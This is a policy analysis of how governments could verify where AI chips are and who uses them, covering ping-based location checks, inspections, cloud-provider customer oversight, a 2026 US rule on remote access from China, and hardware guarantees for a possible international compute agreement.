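Suppose a Singaporean cloud company legally buys 5,000 H200s and installs them in Johor, in southern Malaysia. An AI developer in Hangzhou rents all of them through a subsidiary in Singapore. Its engineers stay in China, send their training data to Johor over the internet, train a model for three months and download it. A model with a trillion parameters is about 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send to Hangzhou in under half an hour.

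Each week a server in Singapore pings the chips, and their signed replies arrive within 2 milliseconds. The chips must therefore be within 300 kilometres of Singapore, so they can't be in China. The chips pass the check because they are where they should be.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou rents 5,000 chips from a cloud provider through a Singaporean subsidiary. An inspector would count 5,000 chips with the right serial numbers, and a satellite photograph would show an ordinary data centre. But the cloud provider knows from its billing which account rents the chips and for how many hours, and it could find the parent company by looking into who owns the subsidiary.

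Something similar may have happened at Megaspeed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company signed Alibaba as its anchor customer, then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McQue reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A location check might have helped test the separate allegation that some of its chips went to China, but it could not have revealed any remote rentals.

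| | Features on the chip | Physical inspection | Cloud customer checks | Intelligence methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What they show** | Which chip replied, roughly where it is, what firmware it runs | What equipment is in the building that day | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long | Suspicious buyers, shipping routes, large new data centres |
| **What they miss** | The user; chips that are offline or in transit | Remote users; changes between visits | Chips held by companies that don't report | Most individual chips and their users |
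| **Cost as chips multiply** | Rises slowly | Rises with the number of sites | Rises with the number of large customers | Rises with the number of investigations |
| **Intrusiveness** | Low for location, high for a shut-off | High, because outsiders enter the building | Medium, because the provider investigates its customers | Varies; the owner usually doesn't know |
| **Time to deploy** | About six months for location checks, years for hardened hardware | Already in use, but short of staff | Partly required since November 2026 | Already in use |
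| **Typical failure** | A stolen key, or a chip that stays silent | Replica equipment or a staged visit | A provider that prefers not to know | False paperwork, or a tracker that smugglers find |

### CSET's study of location methods

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared ways of locating chips on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, BIS should be able to confirm a chip's location independently, the location should be precise enough to be useful, a smuggler should not be able to fake it easily, and BIS should be able to run the check repeatedly.

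The study covers physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellite navigation, the networks a chip connects to, or pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. For example, Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use AI to fake the video feed sent to a remote inspector.

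CSET compared the two methods that passed, ping checks and inspections, by simulating their costs and how many diverted chips they would detect in more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any of them. This is strong evidence that ping checks are more cost-effective, because the result does not depend on a single guess about costs or smuggling. However, a simulation can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of, and a secret attack on the chips' keys could make ping checks worthless.

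CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". This is more cautious than the IAPS estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a software-only system.

Ping checks should also become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips and sites grows. Suppose an inspection costs $25,000 and BIS wants four a year at every site. It would pay $20 million a year for 200 sites and $100 million for 1,000. Inspectors can check a sample of the chips at each site, so the cost depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. A large ping network, with 500 servers at an assumed $25,000 a year each, would cost $12.5 million a year. It might need few new servers to cover the extra 800 sites, though BIS would have more failed replies to investigate.

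CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and to make smugglers spend money on evading the checks. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET also thinks people have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. The Johor example shows one of the clearest limits, because BIS would not learn what it most wanted to know even if the check worked perfectly.

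### Who should run the checks

An AI chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If each company were responsible only for the chips it held, a chip could disappear between two of them without either having to report it. CSET therefore recommends that a single organisation know where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this, though CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to operate the servers used for these checks.

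During CSET's proposed test period, companies could choose their own method, and BIS could let them keep choosing afterwards. For now, only inspections and ping checks meet CSET's criteria, so those would be the only real options.

The list of where chips are supposed to be matters as much as the timing servers. A prompt reply from a chip in Johor is reassuring only if the chip is supposed to be there. CNAS (2025) suggests that BIS could require companies to notify it of every export, re-export and change of ownership. IAPS would combine location checks with a central chip registry. Inspectors would also benefit from such a list, because without one they have to rely on the owner's account of what should be in the building.

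Semiconductor Engineering describes an alternative in which computers regularly confirm that they are still near the same neighbours, without revealing their locations. This is less intrusive, but it works better against someone who steals a few servers than against someone who moves the whole cluster.

### What inspectors can find

CSET's measure, diverted chips found per dollar, leaves out some benefits of inspections. Inspectors can open boxes, trace cables and question staff. They can also check chips that are offline, and broken seals may reveal tampering that a forged reply would hide. If the law gives them access to the data centre's contracts, they may also learn who rents the chips. In the Johor example, the contracts would at least lead them to the subsidiary in Singapore.

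The main weakness of inspections is the time between visits. If inspectors come every three months on a fixed schedule, an owner could remove chips the day after a visit and have almost three months to bring in replicas. Random visits make this much riskier, but if the average stays at four a year, some gaps will be longer than three months. A weekly ping check would normally flag missing chips within days.

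Inspections are also the most visibly intrusive option. American officials generally need the owner's agreement to enter a foreign data centre, and often the host government's too. A video walkthrough avoids the trip, but Avellar and Grunewald consider it easier to stage than an in-person visit.

### What cloud companies know

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make the case for using cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Many developers rent computing power because large data centres are so expensive to build. Governments already use private companies as intermediaries in other industries. Banks must identify their customers and help stop illegal payments, and airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding.

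A cloud company would have four roles in this scheme:

- It would protect developers' models and data from theft.
- It would keep records of who uses its chips and how much.
- It would verify customers' identities and some of what they say about their work.
- It would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

Cloud companies already collect much of the information needed to supervise customers, because they use it for billing and for managing their machines. Heim and colleagues think this information would probably let the companies tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and measure the total computation, without reading the customer's code or data. For example, training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day.

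A cloud company currently can't verify what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which relies on protected hardware in the chip, could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Cloud companies would then depend on a chip feature to check these facts.

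The cost should stay manageable because the rules would apply only to the few customers who use enormous amounts of computing power. But customer checks are more intrusive than ping checks, which, according to Transformer, reveal neither a chip's exact location nor the data it processes. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American cloud companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

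Customers could also try to evade the checks. A developer might split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole job. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to report in a standard format, so that regulators can combine the reports. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules, so they consider international adoption essential.

A harder problem for cloud supervision is that many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies' internal use of chips, but a company would then be supervising itself or a close partner. Cloud supervision therefore suits an outside customer who rents chips better than a company like Google, which develops models in its own data centres.

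The US government had already started to supervise cloud providers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cloud supervision returned in November 2026 as part of export controls.

### The rule of November 2026

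In 2009, and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The developer in Hangzhou could therefore rent chips in Johor that nobody could legally ship to Hangzhou without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that was meant to end this. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS has to enforce it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

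Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so the Hangzhou developer can't avoid it by renting through its Singaporean subsidiary. BIS decides on applications case by case.

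"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed. An H100 or H200 has just under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 chips. The 5,000 chips in Johor are more than six times the limit. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which Biden's order required developers to report a training run. The limit leaves Chinese companies room for modest projects, such as a training run a tenth that size in about a year, but makes training at the largest scale very slow.

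Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the rule harder to avoid:

- If data centres are linked so that they work as one, their computing power counts together.
- If a data centre starts with permitted customers and later rents enough chips to the Hangzhou developer, it needs a licence at that point. This applies even if its owner had no part in the original export.
- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

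Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American-headquartered companies do not need the separate new licence for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, as long as they file monthly reports. But an American cloud company in Johor would still need permission to serve the Hangzhou developer.

The rule is narrower than the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed. It depends mainly on who owns the customer and much less on what the customer is doing. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A developer could claim to be building one while training a chatbot, so the cloud company might need workload checks like those Heim and colleagues describe. Nobody has shown publicly that these checks could reliably tell the two apart when the customer is trying to hide the difference.

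A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres. It would have trouble using all 7,000 to train a single model, because training requires chips to exchange data very quickly. But it could use them to run finished models for its customers, since each site can answer requests separately.

The rule's most important weakness is that it depends on what companies know about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. But a cloud company that earns money from a large customer may not want to investigate its ownership closely. The Council on Foreign Relations says the Megaspeed case shows the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies.

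The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so there is no good evidence yet of how well it works. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the treatment of linked data centres to be key issues. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

### Trackers, trade records and satellite images

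US authorities have secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips, but only in selected shipments under investigation, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The shipments included products from Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

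A tracker works while the chips are in transit, when a ping check can't reach them, and its record of the journey can help prosecutors. But officials have to decide in advance which shipments look suspicious. Smugglers can also search for trackers, and they have had more reason to do so since the press reports of 2025. A tracker hidden in the packaging stops following the servers once smugglers unpack them.

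Trade and company records cover more shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used them to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and through Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. Such investigations can reveal who controls a shell company, which no chip can do. But they often happen after the chips have arrived, and smugglers can falsify the paperwork.

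Satellite images are useful mainly for large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs roughly 14 megawatts, and an analyst may recognise it by its cooling equipment and electrical connections. A cluster of 500 chips needs less than a megawatt and could sit unnoticed in a warehouse. Even at a large site, satellite images can't show which chips are inside or who is using them.

These older methods probably miss a lot of smuggling. The cases known from indictments and press investigations add up to less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China, and many were discovered only after the chips had gone.

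### Combining the methods

Avellar and Grunewald suggest running cheap ping checks on every chip, then asking for a video or sending an inspector when something looks wrong. This limits the expensive checks to the few chips that need them. Inspectors can also check air-gapped sites, and trackers can follow the riskiest shipments until the chips are installed and ping checks can begin.

Even together, these methods would probably miss the rental in Johor unless an inspector could examine the customer's contract and ownership. The cloud company can examine these more easily, so its customer checks are the best addition for detecting such rentals. Location checks would support those checks by showing that the chips are still at a data centre whose operator has to report.

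But the cloud company might hide the customer. Over a 30-day month, its 5,000 chips could do up to 3.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the company shows BIS bills for only 1.6 million and says the chips were idle the rest of the time. The building's electricity records would give BIS a rough idea of whether that was true. A tamper-resistant meter in each chip could give a much more exact answer, though it still couldn't identify the hidden customer. Such meters need more research before BIS could rely on them against a dishonest owner.

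Of the four methods, only chip features could let BIS check every connected chip each week without sending anyone or trusting the company that holds it. An operating licence could also stop a smuggled chip that no inspector can find. A cloud company can cut off a customer just as effectively, but only while it controls the chips and is willing to act. Chip features therefore add most where the owner may be dishonest or inspectors can't get in. At a well-run cloud company that cooperates with BIS, customer records are already more informative than anything the chips could report.

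## Is it worth building the features before anyone needs them?

It is probably worth designing and testing hardened features now, because a government that started during a crisis could wait three and a half to six years for them. Putting them on every chip in advance would cost several times as much as designing them. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how much good an international agreement on AI would do. The strongest reason for doubt is that AI developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability.

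### Paying for a choice

Option value is the value of being able to do something later, whether or not anyone ever does it. An empty cable duct is cheap to lay under a new road but expensive to add afterwards, so it can be worth buying even if nobody ever runs a cable through it.

CNAS argues that once the law requires the features in the most powerful chips, "they need not be used immediately", but governments could use them to respond quickly to a new threat. O'Gara and colleagues say that research on the features cannot be "purely reactive", because changes to hardware take a long time to reach production. They want researchers to create tools that governments can later use or ignore.

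The argument for building early matters mainly for tamper-proof meters and operating licences, whose main purpose would be to enforce an agreement that nobody has signed yet. BIS already has a use for location checks, and firmware can deliver them in months.

### Why states want proof

Suppose two countries would both be better off if neither trained a dangerous model. Each values mutual restraint at 10, an open race at 0, and being the only one to hold back at −40. If a country thinks there is a chance q that the other will secretly cheat, the expected value of restraint is 10 × (1 − q) − 40 × q, which is positive only if q is below 20 percent. A country that puts the chance at 30 percent will race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. A check that brought its estimate down to 10 percent would lead it to hold back instead.

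*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that international agreements are hard to make because states have no third party they all trust to check compliance. Its "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", the design described earlier with a secure processor sealed in beside each AI chip, is meant to fill that role. The processor could prove facts about a training run without revealing the model, or block a run above an agreed size. Blocking matters if a single violation could do so much damage that punishing it afterwards would be pointless.

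The owner could inspect everything the processor sent out, and the design would be open source so that rival governments could look for backdoors. The *flex HEGs memo* adds that running compliance checks on the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspectors. That would greatly help governments that do not want foreigners in their data centres, but it depends on hardware that a state cannot break.

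Such hardware was a long way off in 2024. The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues described an early one, built from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, that was not intended to meet all the security requirements. They expected the full research to take several years and wanted it to begin at once. They answered anyone who saw no need for it by saying that two years earlier nobody had seen a need for an international AI safety summit either.

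### Replacing the chips already in use

A new circuit feature doesn't affect chips already in use. But the world's stock of AI computing power grows so fast that those chips soon make up only a small share. If the stock grows g-fold each year and every new chip has the feature, the older chips' share after t years is 1 ÷ gᵗ, even if none of them wears out. With 2.5-fold annual growth, their share after two years is 1 ÷ 2.5² = 16 percent.

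Recent estimates are close to that rate. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You find that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This measures sales, but the stock eventually grows at the same rate if sales growth is steady. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts growth in the stock itself at 2.6-fold, which lowers the older chips' share after two years to 15 percent. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge in sales.

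| Yearly growth of the stock | Older chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in AI chip sales is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If growth is slowing, work on the features would have to start earlier, because older chips without them would matter for longer.

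Engineers have to start early enough to design the feature and then replace older chips before governments need it. Suppose governments want it on 85 percent of the world's AI computing power by January 2032. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the first chips with the feature have to go on sale by January 2030. If the design takes 18 months, the low end of CNAS's range, engineers can start as late as July 2028. If it takes four years, the high end, they should have started by January 2026.

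But a small share can still be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that, running at 40 percent of its top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days. So an agreement to limit training would still need inspectors or some other check on the older chips, at least on large groups of them.

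### What the option is worth

The value of having the features ready is roughly the chance that governments will want an agreement limiting computing power, times the chance that the agreement would succeed with the features and fail without them, times the value of the agreement. Suppose these are 10 percent, 20 percent and $500 billion. Having the features ready is then worth $10 billion (0.1 × 0.2 × $500 billion). Putting hardened features on 10 million chips would cost about $6.1 billion on the illustrative figures used earlier, so it would be worth doing.

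All three inputs are guesses. The table changes one at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input | Low guess | High guess | What the option is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments want a deal | 2% | 20% | $2 billion to $20 billion |
| Chance that the features make the difference | 5% | 50% | $2.5 billion to $25 billion |
| Value of the agreement | $10 billion | $10 trillion | $0.2 billion to $200 billion |

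The value of the agreement matters far more than anything else, including the cost. The low figure might suit an agreement under which governments only report large training runs. The high figure is roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year, but someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may find it much too low. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about what the option is worth, even if engineers estimate the cost of the parts carefully.

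A small chance of a very large benefit can justify almost any expense, so a small chance of very large harm should count too. If the features had a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage through misuse or a cyberattack, the expected loss would be $5 billion. That would cut the option's value from $10 billion to $5 billion, which is less than the $6.1 billion cost.

### How likely is a deal?

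The United States and China, the governments that matter most, are talking about AI but have not publicly agreed to limit it. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The summit's only concrete results on AI were a continuing dialogue and a plan to discuss how the two sides might notify each other of incidents.

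Trump and Xi went a little further at Shenzhen on 19 November, where they agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

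The talks so far do not create a need for chip features. Two governments can warn each other about accidents without checking anyone's hardware, and chip features cannot verify whether a general approved a strike. The talks do show that both leaders are willing to discuss AI safety, which makes a later limit on computing power easier to imagine. A 2 to 20 percent chance of such a limit over the next several years seems reasonable, but the talks are not a good reason to choose the top of that range.

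A real limit would also require more of the United States than the current bills do. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Requiring the features only on exported chips would therefore leave out most of the computing power China would want to check. American companies would have to let a rival government verify claims about their own chips, and Huawei would have to build equivalent features that the US government trusted.

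Rival companies may want such proof before governments do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt "common limits" on their models and pass each one only when they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but disputed the one Pachocki chose (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Competitors who promise to hold back face much the same problem as the two countries in the example above.

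### If AI needs less computing power

Chip features can restrain AI only to the extent that AI depends on large numbers of chips, and algorithms are improving quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
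|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

On these figures, a job that needed one of the world's larger data centres would fit in a small room three years later. Older chips without the feature would also become more useful. After two years they would make up only 15 percent of the total, but each could do work that took 36 before.

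The last rows of the table may be exaggerated. Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*), so someone with 150 chips might gain far less than sixfold a year.

The problem has already arrived, according to Anthropic's own figures. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. California and New York use that threshold in their AI laws, as President Biden's order did. Kaplan says most of the recent growth in ability has come from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed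 that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Some readers thought this seriously weakened the case for compute agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one well-known plan relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to be dangerous, which gets harder as the minimum dangerous size shrinks. Another user replied that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

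Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. If that is right, cutting a company's research computing power by 80 percent would roughly halve its rate of progress (0.2^0.45 = 0.48).

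A rule meant to keep everyone from getting a particular capability weakens every year as the computing power needed for it falls, so hardware that arrives in 2033 may be too late to help. A rule meant to slow the leading developers could last longer, since they would still want all the chips they could get. But it would have to cover all of a company's computing over months, not just its largest training run.

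### Checking an agreement without the chip

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose checking such a rule using company records. Each company would log the chip-hours, model and purpose of all its work, and publish how it divides its computing power. Independent auditors would check the logs. In one example, research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of total computing power.

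Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with a million H100-equivalents could still hide 60,000 of them, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would greatly reduce how much work a company could hide, but it would not show whether a chip was doing research or serving customers, so an auditor would still need the logs.

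This plan could start far sooner than one that depends on new hardware. Larsen and Dean propose beginning in January 2027 and using the time gained to set up something more durable. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit independent evaluators. These arrangements suit American companies that want to cooperate. Two hostile governments would have more trouble agreeing on auditors, so chip features are more likely to matter between them.

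### Rules written too early

Engineers who design a feature years before anyone uses it have to guess what the rule will be, and even a sensible guess can easily be wrong. Pachocki, for example, proposes basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan objects that this leaves out everything a model learns later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), which should make it stronger, but it scored lower on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149). A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

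Petrie and colleagues propose making the rules programmable. If 10²⁶ operations turns out to be the wrong limit, an update can change it to 10²⁵ without new hardware. But a programmable chip can also enforce bad rules, and a government could use a dormant control for purposes unrelated to safety.

Their design has two protections against that. A chip would accept new rules only if a set number of authorised parties signed them, such as five governments out of seven. An owner who disliked the new rules could also switch permanently to a basic set that limited only how many chips could work together. The first protection is useful as long as the signatories have different interests. The second gets weaker as AI needs fewer chips, because a cluster that was too small to be dangerous when the engineers chose the limit might be able to train a dangerous model a few years later.

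### Designing first and installing later

A government could have a control designed and tested now and add the parts to chips only when they are needed. This would avoid most of the cost of putting a dormant control on every chip, because in the example parts account for $5 billion of the $6.1 billion and design for only about $1 billion. Compared with doing nothing, it would also cut the wait after a crisis from between three and a half and six years to little more than two, most of which would be spent replacing older chips.

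Part of that wait could overlap with diplomacy. If Washington and Beijing required the parts on new chips from the day they opened formal talks on a training limit, chips with the feature would make up about 85 percent of the total after two years. If the talks failed, the two countries would have paid for parts they did not need, though some customers would still value the protection against theft.

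An unmaintained design would go out of date because chipmakers change their products every year or two. Engineers would have to keep adapting it to new chips and paying outsiders to attack it. At the earlier rate of $500,000 per engineer, a team of 100 would cost $50 million a year, or $250 million over five years. Even on the table's low guess for the chance of a deal, the option would be worth $2 billion if the features were ready in time.

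## Do the controls serve AI safety or national advantage?

The same chip features could keep American chips out of China or help all countries, including the United States, limit dangerous AI development. The feature closest to widespread use, a location check on exported chips, mainly serves American export policy, though work on it could still provide tools for a later safety agreement. Other governments are unlikely to trust a control that only the US government can operate, and they gained another reason to distrust it in June 2026.

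### How to tell the aims apart

Suppose a developer spends 90 days training a model on 32,000 H100s, and the model turns out to be good at designing weapons. If the chips are in Texas, a location check on exports does not apply to them. If a smuggler has moved them to Shenzhen, the check may show that they are missing, even if the model being trained on them is harmless. A safety rule would depend on the size of the training run or the model's abilities, and would be the same in Texas and Shenzhen.

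Three questions about a proposal's design help to show which aim it serves:

- Whose chips does it cover? A location check on exports restrains only foreign buyers. A training report required of every AI chip would also restrain OpenAI and Google.
- What does it check? A brief from the United Nations (2025) lists several things that inspectors could verify now or soon, including where chips are, how developers divide computing power, where training data came from and whether developers followed safety procedures. Anti-smuggling rules mainly need the location, while a safety agreement would need much of the rest.
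- Who holds the keys? If only the US Commerce Department can sign operating licences, it can refuse them for its own reasons. If rival governments have to sign together, each can stop the others from doing that.

Answering these questions shows what a design can do, but not always what its supporters want. If every developer had to report its training runs only to the US government, the rule would cover American companies, but US officials would also learn what foreign ones were doing. A rule that covers only foreigners can also have a safety purpose. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, think location checks could help keep advanced chips from terrorist groups.

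### Who backs which design

US officials have mostly presented chip tracking as a way to enforce export controls. In August 2025 a senior official said Washington was exploring better location tracking. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) described this as part of a plan to curb smuggling and keep American technology dominant.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, is meant for agreements between rivals. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and two ARIA staff members helped write the earlier interim report on the design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also wants rules that apply to everyone. Its *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements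 About AI Development* says governments should be able to verify what both foreign and domestic developers do.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, combined safety and national advantage in its 2025 advice to the US government. According to Gomes, it recommended continuous licensing of the chips used for certain advanced models, along with location features to detect unauthorised use abroad.

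| Proposal | Proposed or backed by | Whose chips | Who would control it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Senator Cotton, Representative Foster, the Center for AI Safety's campaign arm | Exported chips | The US government | National control |
| Near-term export checks | Avellar and Grunewald | Exported chips | BIS, with exporters | National control |
| Security module | CNAS | All high-performance data-centre chips | A chipmaker or regulator | National control, with possible safety uses later |
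| Licences for advanced AI | Future of Life Institute | Chips behind certain advanced models | The US government | Both |
| Flexible guarantees | ARIA, researchers at IAPS | AI chips in all participating countries | Several governments together | Shared restraint |
| Chip registry and shared export licences | MIRI | AI chips in all participating countries | A central regulator or international authority | Shared restraint |

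Some people work on both kinds of proposal. Onni Aarne, for example, co-wrote CNAS's plan for a security module, the IAPS study of location checks, and the papers on flexible guarantees.

### Could export controls produce tools for a treaty?

Supporters of both aims argue that export enforcement gives companies and governments a reason to pay for verification tools before a treaty exists. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* argues for building such tools so that the United States and China could check each other's promises. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that research and policy work done now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. One of its schemes would put simple verification hardware in data centres and do the checking in a separate data centre that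 both sides had verified.

Ansari quotes a description of the American chip controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". A treaty would need a way to find out who uses a chip after it is sold, which the controls still lack.

*International Security Applications* describes how operating licences would serve both aims. Smuggled chips would stop working once their licences expired. Licences would also help if a government that had signed a treaty hid 10,000 chips and said that thieves had taken them. The other parties couldn't easily disprove this, but they could ask for proof that nobody would renew the missing chips' licences.

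The same paper argues that rival governments would probably not accept existing commercial hardware, because chipmakers rush new products to market and their customers can't easily judge how secure they are. A very suspicious government might insist on a completely new design. Export controls are therefore more likely to supply a treaty with useful engineering knowledge than with finished hardware. That knowledge could still save years of work on tamper-proofing.

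Treaty members could also run export controls together. MIRI describes a shared list of restricted countries, with an international authority issuing licences. MIRI thinks this arrangement would be hard to sustain if a member decided to break it.

### What China objects to

CSIS expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking as American overreach and as a reason for China to develop its own technology. Chinese officials and state media have already made similar complaints about other American controls.

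In August 2025, after Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some chip shipments, China's state news agency Xinhua said the practice showed the "instincts of a surveillance empire", according to Daily Sabah. Xinhua's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned in April 2026 against a group of export control bills in the US House of Representatives. One of them, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. China's foreign ministry accuses Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*.

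China could also make it illegal to cooperate. In May 2025 its commerce ministry said that anyone who helped enforce American guidance against Huawei's AI chips might break Chinese law, including the law against foreign sanctions, according to Asia News Network's *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (2025). If Beijing took the same view of location checks, a Chinese company with legally imported H200s could be breaking Chinese law by letting them reply to an American server.

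The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) published a milder opinion article by a doctoral candidate at China Foreign Affairs University. The article, which is not an official statement, accepts that the Chip Security Act responds to legitimate security concerns but warns that attackers could exploit built-in tracking.

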